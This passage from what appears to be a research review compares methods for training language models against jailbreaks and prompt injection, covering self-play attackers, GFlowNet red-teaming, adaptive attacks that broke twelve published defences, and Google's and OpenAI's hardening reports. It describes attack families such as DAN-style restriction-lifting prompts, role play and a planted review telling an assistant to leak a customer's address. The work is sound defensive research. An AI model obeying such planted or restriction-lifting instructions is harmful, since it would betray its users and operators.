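The researchers also trained a defender-only version by reinforcement learning on a static dataset. During training, it quickly became almost perfectly harmless and refused harmful prompts more reliably than the self-play model. It did worse on prompts from outside that dataset, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to static attacks. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, in per cent. The first four columns show attack success rates on sets of adversarial prompts, and the last shows the share of safe prompts answered. DAN ("Do Anything Now")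 is a collection of hand-written prompts that tell a model to ignore its restrictions.

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 95.6 |
| Defender only | 9.4 | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 96.8 |
| Self-play | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 97.1 |
| Self-play, no private reasoning | 4.7 | 30.8 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 94.7 |
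| Defender only, plus chat data | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 96.9 |
| Self-play, plus chat data | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 96.3 |

Self-play beat defender-only training on all four sets when neither model got extra chat data. But both models became worse at following ordinary instructions, and their win rates against a reference model fell from 36.9% to between 21% and 23%. Adding supervised training on ordinary conversations raised the win rates to 38.1% for self-play and 35.5% for defender-only training. It also removed self-play's advantage on DAN and shrank its advantage on the other three sets. The defender-only models still improved on the untrained model on all four sets, so they generalised to outside attacks, though less well than self-play.

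This comparison is fairer than CHASE's in one respect, because XSTest compliance is nearly equal across the trained models. The paper is less clear about what the defender-only model was trained on. It describes its reinforcement learning prompts as plain harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak, but elsewhere calls the defender-only data static attacks. If these are the same prompts, the defender-only model was never trained on disguised requests. Its disadvantage would then show the value of training on jailbreaks at all, whether or not they change over time.

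The attacker-only version, trained against a frozen defender, gives more direct evidence about variety. When GPT-4o sorted its attacks into 35 tactics, 86.3% fell under a single one, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks. By the paper's calculation, the attacker-only model used the equivalent of 1.9 equally common tactics and the self-play model 4.6. The researchers didn't train a defender on the attacker-only model's prompts, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra tactics mattered.

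One row of the table gives reason to doubt that varied attacks mattered much. The self-play version without private reasoning produced the least diverse attacks of the versions compared. With the 14-billion-parameter model, its defender was still about as robust as the full self-play version's and much more robust than the defender-only one. If its attacks were also the least diverse at that size, variety can't explain all of the benefit of self-play. However, removing the reasoning also changes how the defender works, which could hide the effect of less varied attacks.

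### Four versions of one defender

Results are hard to compare across papers that use different base models. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid this problem by using Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, as in two earlier methods, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. AdvGame, which Paulus and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains separate attacker and defender models with a method like DPO. The table gives attack success rates in the first four columns and compliance with harmless requests in the last two, all in per cent.

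| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

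AdvGame resisted the most attacks but answered fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts. AdvGRPO with the smaller attacker answered them as often as the base model did. AdvGRPO changed general abilities little. Its defenders scored 73.3% to 73.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 73.5% before training and about 72% for the other two methods.

Bullwinkel and colleagues took the rows for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from the AdvGame paper. Self-RedTeam's own paper reports much better results for the same base model, with the success rate on DAN falling from 39.0% to 22.2% and XSTest compliance at 96.0%. The two papers report nearly the same DAN result for the untrained model, so the tests are probably similar and the trained models different. By its own paper's figures, Self-RedTeam does slightly better than AdvGRPO on DAN but still worse on WildJailbreak, at 48.9%.

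With the larger attacker, 24.0% of DAN prompts still worked after AdvGRPO training, compared with 4.7% of HarmBench prompts. The untrained model was also weaker on DAN, which explains part of the gap, but training removed only 39% of the successful attacks on DAN, compared with about 75% on HarmBench and WildJailbreak and 93% on WildGuardTest.

Bullwinkel and colleagues give DAN as an example of a weakness that the attacker's narrow range may explain. A defender that practised mostly on thrillers would have seen little of DAN's older style, in which the user orders the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. CHASE's attacker also favoured fiction, and 27.8% of hand-written role-play prompts still worked on its defender. The explanation is plausible, but a narrow attacker can't have been a problem everywhere, because AdvGRPO reduced attack success by three quarters on WildJailbreak, which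 contains many kinds of jailbreak.

AdvGame also used a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and it reduced the rate on DAN to 10.3%. This would support the conjecture if its attacks were more varied than AdvGRPO's, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't compare the diversity of the two. AdvGame's lower XSTest compliance also suggests that its defender may simply be more cautious. A direct test would train one defender against AdvGRPO's usual attacker and another against a more varied version. Bullwinkel and colleagues had an attacker with an entropy bonus, but they didn't train a defender on its attacks.

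The ablation gives an idea of how much such results can vary by chance. Over three training runs with the larger attacker, the full method had a mean attack success rate of 22.9% on DAN, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. Without the attacker's head start, the mean rose to 29.4%, with a standard deviation of 6.0. On WildJailbreak, that version's rate varied by 16.9 points. Each figure in the main comparison comes from a single run, so the difference between 25.7% and 24.0% on DAN is too small to distinguish from chance. A stronger attacker may well have helped on WildJailbreak, where the rate fell from 31.7% to 21.2%, but compliance with harmless requests from the same collection also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%.

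### Attackers that sample in proportion to reward

The most direct evidence on diversity comes from training defenders on the attacks found by attackers built to find many. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) use a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If the bookshop's attacker has one prompt for each of its three strategies, and the rewards equal their success rates of 60% for role play, 50% for persuasion and 10% for encoding, it should use role play 50% of the time, persuasion 42% and encoding 8%.

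For text, as Lee and colleagues note, this is equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The logarithm of the GFlowNet's reward $R(x)$ plays the part of the ordinary reward, and the entropy has a weight of 1. Their reward is

$$R(x)=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\text{toxic}}\big]\Big)\cdot p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

The first factor rises with the toxicity of the target's answers, and the second favours prompts to which the starting model assigns high probability. A smaller $\beta$ makes the attacker concentrate on the prompts that draw the most toxic answers. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and the second factor left out, the bookshop's attacker would use role play 86% of the time and almost never encode a question.

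Training minimises

$$\big(\log Z+\log p(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2,$$

where $p(x)$ is the attacker's probability of writing $x$ and $Z$ is a learned estimate of the total reward over all possible prompts. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then $p(x)=R(x)/Z$, as required. Unlike GRPO, this method can keep learning from prompts it found long ago, because the loss doesn't depend on which policy produced them.

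The GFlowNet alone did badly against safety-trained targets, where few prompts earn a high reward. Only 12% of its prompts worked on Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google. Lee and colleagues therefore saved the natural and effective prompts it found during training and trained a fresh copy of the original language model to imitate them, weighting each prompt equally. The retrained attacker succeeded 85% of the time. An attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, succeeded 98% of the time but wrote almost the same prompt over and over. Hong and colleagues' curiosity-driven method found no prompts that worked.

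Next they trained six versions of Gemma-2b-it, each to refuse 1,024 prompts from a different attack method, and tested every version on every method's attacks. The version trained on the retrained GFlowNet's attacks was the most robust to the other reinforcement learning methods' attacks. None of the other five versions could withstand the retrained GFlowNet's attacks. Scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed, but those benchmarks don't measure over-refusal.

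These results suggest that training attacks need to be both varied and effective. REINFORCE produced effective attacks without variety, while two simpler methods produced varied attacks that rarely worked. The comparison is extreme, however, since a defender unsurprisingly learns little from 1,024 near-copies of one prompt, or from curiosity-driven prompts that it already handled safely.

These attackers also differ in more than an exploration term. REINFORCE had a KL penalty, under which the optimal policy is also spread out, so the methods have similar optimal policies. They differ in how they weigh toxicity against naturalness, whether they reuse old prompts, and whether they retrain at the end. Any of these differences could explain why one attacker collapsed and the other didn't.

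The attacks also differ in kind from most jailbreaks. The published examples are plain requests for harmful help with different subjects, such as fraud or drugs, and Lee and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work. Training a defender on these attacks exposes it to a wider range of harmful subjects, but may do little to prepare it for requests about a subject it has already seen that are disguised in a new way.

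### Cross-tests with repeated trials

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, trace much of the GFlowNet's instability to the estimate of $Z$. Their version, S-GFN, compares two prompts at a time:

$$\left[\log\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2.$$

Both prompts share the same $Z$, so it cancels. If one prompt has a reward of 0.6 and another 0.3, the attacker only has to learn to write the first twice as often. S-GFN skips pairs with nearly equal rewards, because small differences may be noise from the classifier. It also sets the reward to zero if a prompt's least likely tokens are too improbable. Without a constraint on fluency, both the ordinary GFlowNet and the pairwise version ended up writing gibberish and found no successful attacks.

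Kwon and colleagues measured variety by grouping the successful attacks among 1,024 prompts into clusters with similar meaning. S-GFN's attacks formed 134 clusters, the ordinary GFlowNet's about 18, curiosity-driven PPO's 4 and plain PPO's 3. They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to give a stock refusal to one method's attacks, and tested it on the attacks from all the other methods. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three trials.

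| Attacks from | No defence | Trained on GFlowNet | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Trained on Rainbow Teaming | Trained on S-GFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Curiosity-driven PPO | 36.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8 | 4.7 | 19.9 | 64.1 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| S-GFN | 92.6 | 22.5 | 56.3 | 83.2 | 0.8 |

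The clearest contrast is between the defenders trained on attacks from the two GFlowNets. The defender trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks remained vulnerable to 22.5% of S-GFN's, while the one trained on S-GFN's attacks blocked practically all of the ordinary GFlowNet's. Both attackers started from the same model and fine-tuning data, so the wider range of S-GFN's attacks is a likely reason for the difference.

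Across all the methods, though, the number of attack clusters does not reliably predict how good the defender is. Jailbreak-R1 had about 75 clusters and Rainbow Teaming had 33, but the defenders trained on their attacks did worse against S-GFN than the defender trained on attacks from the ordinary GFlowNet, which had 18. Jailbreak-R1's attacks rarely worked on this model, so most of them may have taught the defender nothing new. Similarity between the training and test attacks probably matters too, since the ordinary GFlowNet and S-GFN have a common origin.

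Rainbow Teaming produces varied attacks without reinforcement learning. It asks language models to alter a prompt from an archive arranged by style and topic, and keeps the new version if it is better than the one already stored for that style and topic. This guarantees attacks in every category the archive covers but none outside it. Kwon and colleagues say this is why its attacks fail against defenders trained on similar topics and styles. The same limit could explain why most of the GFlowNets' prompts still succeeded against a defender trained on Rainbow Teaming's attacks. That result is unstable, though, with a standard deviation of 29 points for the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks. Rainbow Teaming's figure of 66.1% against the undefended model is also doubtful, because the accompanying text describes the method's success rate as low.

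Kwon and colleagues didn't train a defender on attacks from plain PPO, the attacker closest to one trained only to succeed. Every defender also trained on the plain harmful requests used to prepare the attackers, and none trained on those requests alone. PPO's attacks failed against all four defenders, so this shared data might have been enough to stop them. The defender trained on S-GFN resisted every attack, but a model that refused every request would do the same, and the results include no test of over-refusal.

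Active Attacks, a related method from Yun and colleagues (2025), trains GFlowNet attackers in several stages. Kwon and colleagues borrowed parts of its set-up but didn't include Active Attacks in these tests.

### What the studies control for

In a clean test of exploration, researchers would train two attackers that differ only in the weight of an entropy or novelty term, then train a defender on each one's attacks. They would leave whole attack families out of both attackers' training, repeat the process with several random seeds, and compare the defenders at equal rates of over-refusal.

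None of these studies does all of this. EG-GRPO's ablation comes closest to changing only the exploration term, though the defender does the exploring and the bonus also rewards new names for manipulations. Zhao and colleagues' work on DiveR-CT similarly compares success-only and curiosity-driven attackers, which differ mainly in the entropy and novelty terms and in the weight on success.

| Method | Difference between the defenders | Changes only the exploration term | Leaves out whole families | Repeats training | Matches over-refusal |
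|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE | Source of the attacks | No | Yes, four for both defenders | No | Not measured for the PAIR-trained defender |
| Self-RedTeam | Static data or self-play | No | No, tests on outside prompts | Three runs for some results | Nearly |
| AdvGRPO | Parts of the co-training method | No | No, tests on outside prompts | Three runs in the ablation | Nearly, in the ablation |
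| GFlowNet with retraining | Attack method | No | No, tests on other methods' attacks | Not stated for defenders | Not measured |
| S-GFN | Attack method | No | No, tests on other methods' attacks | Three trials | Not measured |
| DiveR-CT | Variety terms and constraints | Nearly, for one pair | No, tests on outside prompts | One defender per attacker | Not measured |
| EG-GRPO | Bonus for new manipulations | Nearly | Not in this comparison | No | Not measured for plain GRPO |

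## Tests by adaptive attackers and reports from deployed systems

Most of the tests so far used attacks that researchers designed before the defence existed or developed on other models. A real attacker can study one defence and keep changing the attack until it works.

### Three levels of test

Suppose the bookshop has trained its defender on role play and persuasion. The easiest test uses new prompts from those two families, such as a role play with the detective's landlady. If few of them work, the defender has learned something about role play and persuasion rather than just memorising its training prompts.

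A harder test applies a held-out family of attacks unchanged, for example 1,000 stored questions written in shifted letters. A low attack success rate means that the training carried over to those questions, perhaps because they resemble something the defender had practised on. In the hardest test, an attacker develops prompts against this defender, reads its answers and revises whatever failed. Even if this attacker fails, one with more skill, time or access might still succeed against the bookshop's defender.

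A fixed test, like training on a fixed collection, is concerned with the average prompt, while an adaptive attacker looks for the one that works best. That prompt must work at least as often as the average one in the test, because the attacker can reuse any stored prompt, but a low average doesn't rule out a prompt that works every time. If one encoded question in 10,000 gets the defender to reveal the ending, a test with 1,000 of them will show no failures about 90% of the time. But an attacker who tries 50,000 independent variations has a 99.3% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it repeatedly. An attacker who learns from the answers should need fewer tries.

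Running a standard attack tool live against a defence falls between the second and third levels, because the tool adapts its prompts to the defence but hasn't been redesigned to beat it. Using live attacks instead of stored prompts can still change the result a lot, as it did for CHASE's defender, which withstood stored PAIR prompts but not live ones. Pu and colleagues tested EG-GRPO against four unseen attacks, but these were published methods that nobody had redesigned to beat it, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform at the third level.

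### Twelve defences tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 existing defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used familiar methods, including reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model and a contest with more than 500 human participants, but adapted them to each defence and used much more computing power than usual. The table gives the success rates of their automated attacks. "Injection" means prompt injection.

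| Defence | Approach | Threat | Adaptive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra text in the prompt | Injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Optimised safety prompt | Jailbreak | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training that disrupts harmful hidden states | Jailbreak | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Injection | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training on attacks | Injection | 96% |
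| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test task | Injection | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run without the user's request | Injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Success rates for the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against Meta-SecAlign, so a developer who saw only those figures would have thought the problem nearly solved.

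Circuit breakers failed on every request in the test. This result matters most for unseen jailbreaks because the method's protection shouldn't depend on the prompt.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so the rates are not explained by a judge that counts failed attacks as successes. But their reinforcement learning attacker had five attempts per session and 32 sessions for each sample, so its figures show what a persistent attacker can achieve, not how likely a single prompt is to succeed. They also chose not to study how hard each defence was to break. A defence that makes a working attack a hundred times harder to find could therefore look as bad in this table as one that does nothing, and the difference would matter to a developer who also limits the number of attempts.

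Surviving an automated attacker doesn't show that a defence is robust either. On a subset of the scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke every scenario. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no evaluation can prove a defence robust, and that evaluators can at most try hard to break it and fail.

They also draw a lesson from earlier work on image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of attacks failed there as soon as attackers adapted. Only training that optimised new attacks during training gave real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it covered. This supports co-training, and also exploration, since an attacker that writes mostly thrillers covers very little. But it's only an argument by analogy, and Data Sentinel's detector failed even though its developers had trained it with a minimax objective, which is meant to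 prepare it for an attacker that adapts.

Nasr and colleagues don't describe any of the 12 defences as trained with an entropy bonus or a novelty reward, although Model Armor is proprietary and its training isn't public. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) later ran two adaptive jailbreak methods against the filter Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules in a memory. Some attacks got past both defences, but neither is an example of exploration in training. A search for adaptive tests of defenders trained with exploration found none, though some may exist.

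Among the entropy-based defences, Shen and colleagues' random search against SIRL comes closest to an adaptive test of entropy-guided exploration, but SIRL rewards certainty rather than exploration. There is more evidence on the attacking side, where Yin and colleagues' entropy bonus helped an attacker beat Meta-SecAlign.

### How prompt injection differs from a jailbreak

Ten of those 12 defences were built for prompt injection, which is also the subject of most of what developers have published about hardening their products. A jailbreak comes from a user who wants something the model should refuse, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the user is innocent and a third party has planted an instruction in an email, web page or file.

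Suppose the bookshop's assistant reads customer reviews, and one review tells it to send the current customer's address to a stranger. Sending an address is an ordinary task, but it is wrong here because the instruction came from a review. A model that refuses every harmful request could therefore still obey it. To resist, the model has to track whose instructions it should follow.

A user can also try to override the developer's rules, which is called direct prompt injection. The bookshop's ban on revealing endings is such a rule, because the ending of a crime novel isn't harmful in itself.

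The argument about averages and maximums applies to all of these threats, since in each case the attacker can search for the prompt that works. The percentages are harder to generalize, because a program can check whether the assistant sent the address, but deciding whether an answer is harmful usually takes a judge model, which an attacker can learn to fool. *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI's work on teaching models which instructions take priority, suggests that rewards a program can check may be necessary when attacker and defender train together. Otherwise both could drift from the real goal. If that's right, a method that works for prompt injection may work less well for jailbreaks.

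Some of the benefit may still transfer. In *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, against a fixed attacker that generated new examples during training. The model became more robust to unseen attacks and unfamiliar tasks, and safer on requests for prohibited content.

### Google's tests of Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the same model at both the second and third levels. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, they built automated attackers that plant instructions to steal private information, such as a passport number. These attackers improve their attempts by search and by prompting other language models. The researchers didn't train the attackers with reinforcement learning (RL), so the tests aren't evidence about RL-trained attackers. They did train the defender, Gemini 2.5, on the resulting attacks, using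 both supervised fine-tuning and RL.

The researchers first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against the older Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five software tools absent from the defender's training on attacks. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then let the attackers adapt to Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate, in per cent, of the best attack each method found. Training had included attacks that exploit email but none that exploit the calendar.

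| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

Averaged over the six pairs, the training cut the attack success rate from 89% to 42%. It worked best against beam search, which appends strings of random tokens, and this protection carried over fully to the calendar. But attackers choose their method, and TAP, which writes in natural language, still succeeded there almost every time. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped after replaying the old attacks.

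The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater capability made it easier to attack in natural language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better. Warning Gemini 2.5 in the prompt not to reveal private information cut TAP's success on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had reduced it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of that protection comes from the warning. The warning might also stop the model from sharing information that the user wants shared.

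Adaptive attacks don't always do better than stored ones. In tests of eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0 against three attack methods, the adaptive version matched or beat the stored one in 16 of 24 cases. In the other eight cases, the defence may have given the attacker's search a poor signal without being any harder to break. A thorough test should therefore include stored attacks as well.

### OpenAI's trained attackers

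OpenAI has trained attackers with reinforcement learning and used them on its own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes one for Atlas, a browser whose agent can click and type on the user's behalf. The attacker tests an injection in a simulator and uses the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the attack before submitting it. OpenAI then trained the agent on attacks that had worked and released the new version to all Atlas users.

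OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, but the post gives no success rates before or after the training and no test of the new agent on unseen attacks.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red, OpenAI's later and much larger attacker, starting from GPT-5.5. They used about as much computing power as for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. They then used GPT-Red's prompt injections in training GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

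A smaller controlled experiment compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could try out its attacks on the defender first, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust to held-out direct injections. Self-play can make attacks both more varied and more skilful, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

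The tests of GPT-5.6 belong to different levels:

- Wallace and colleagues left out whole datasets, one whole domain (agentic coding) and some classes of attack that had worked before. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case.
- They replayed attacks that people had written for a 2025 competition. None worked, apart from one apparent success that turned out to be a grading error. But the competitors had developed these attacks against other models.
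- They let GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 live in scenarios from the same competition, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.

Only the last is an adaptive test, and GPT-5.6 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the attacker it used. GPT-Red is a strong attacker. Wallace and colleagues report that it succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. Still, a different attacker might find methods that GPT-Red never used, and the human competitors didn't get to try GPT-5.6.

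Wallace and colleagues also report that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections work on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. That rate is per attempt, so an attacker with 1,000 tries would get through at least once about 39% of the time if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed. But some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others, and there could be a few where injections nearly always work despite the low average.

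OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to known injections in search results and function calls rose from 42% for GPT-5.1 to 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also includes a jailbreak test in which attackers probe the model and adapt over a conversation, using strategies from OpenAI's internal testing. On that test, however, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI treats these results as provisional because it is still changing the test.

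One likely reason is that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, and the attacks they describe adding to GPT-5.6's training were prompt injections. GPT-5.6 seems to have improved mostly against the kind of attack GPT-Red had practised more. In contrast, *IH-Challenge* reported wider safety gains, but the two studies used different models and tests, and other changes in GPT-5.6 could have hidden a small benefit.

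### Single training terms and private attacks

The reports on Gemini, Atlas and GPT-Red don't compare training with and without an entropy bonus or a novelty reward. Wallace and colleagues get a varied attacker by training it against many defenders instead. Differences between one product and the next may also come from changes in the base model, the training data or the rest of the safety training. GPT-5.6's predecessors had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so comparing GPT-5.6 with the model before it doesn't measure the effect of adding such an attacker.

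There is also little data on whether these defences make models less useful. Wallace and colleagues say their over-refusal tests of GPT-5.6 showed that its robustness hadn't come from refusing legitimate requests, but they don't give the refusal rates. Google reports that Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard of chat answers, but the leaderboard measures general usefulness and could easily miss refusals of borderline requests.

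Developers also keep most of their attacks private, because publishing a collection of working attacks would help attackers. So outside researchers can't check how closely GPT-5.6's held-out attacks resembled the ones it trained on. In the leave-one-out experiments on classifiers, the resemblance between held-out and training attacks made a large difference to the results.
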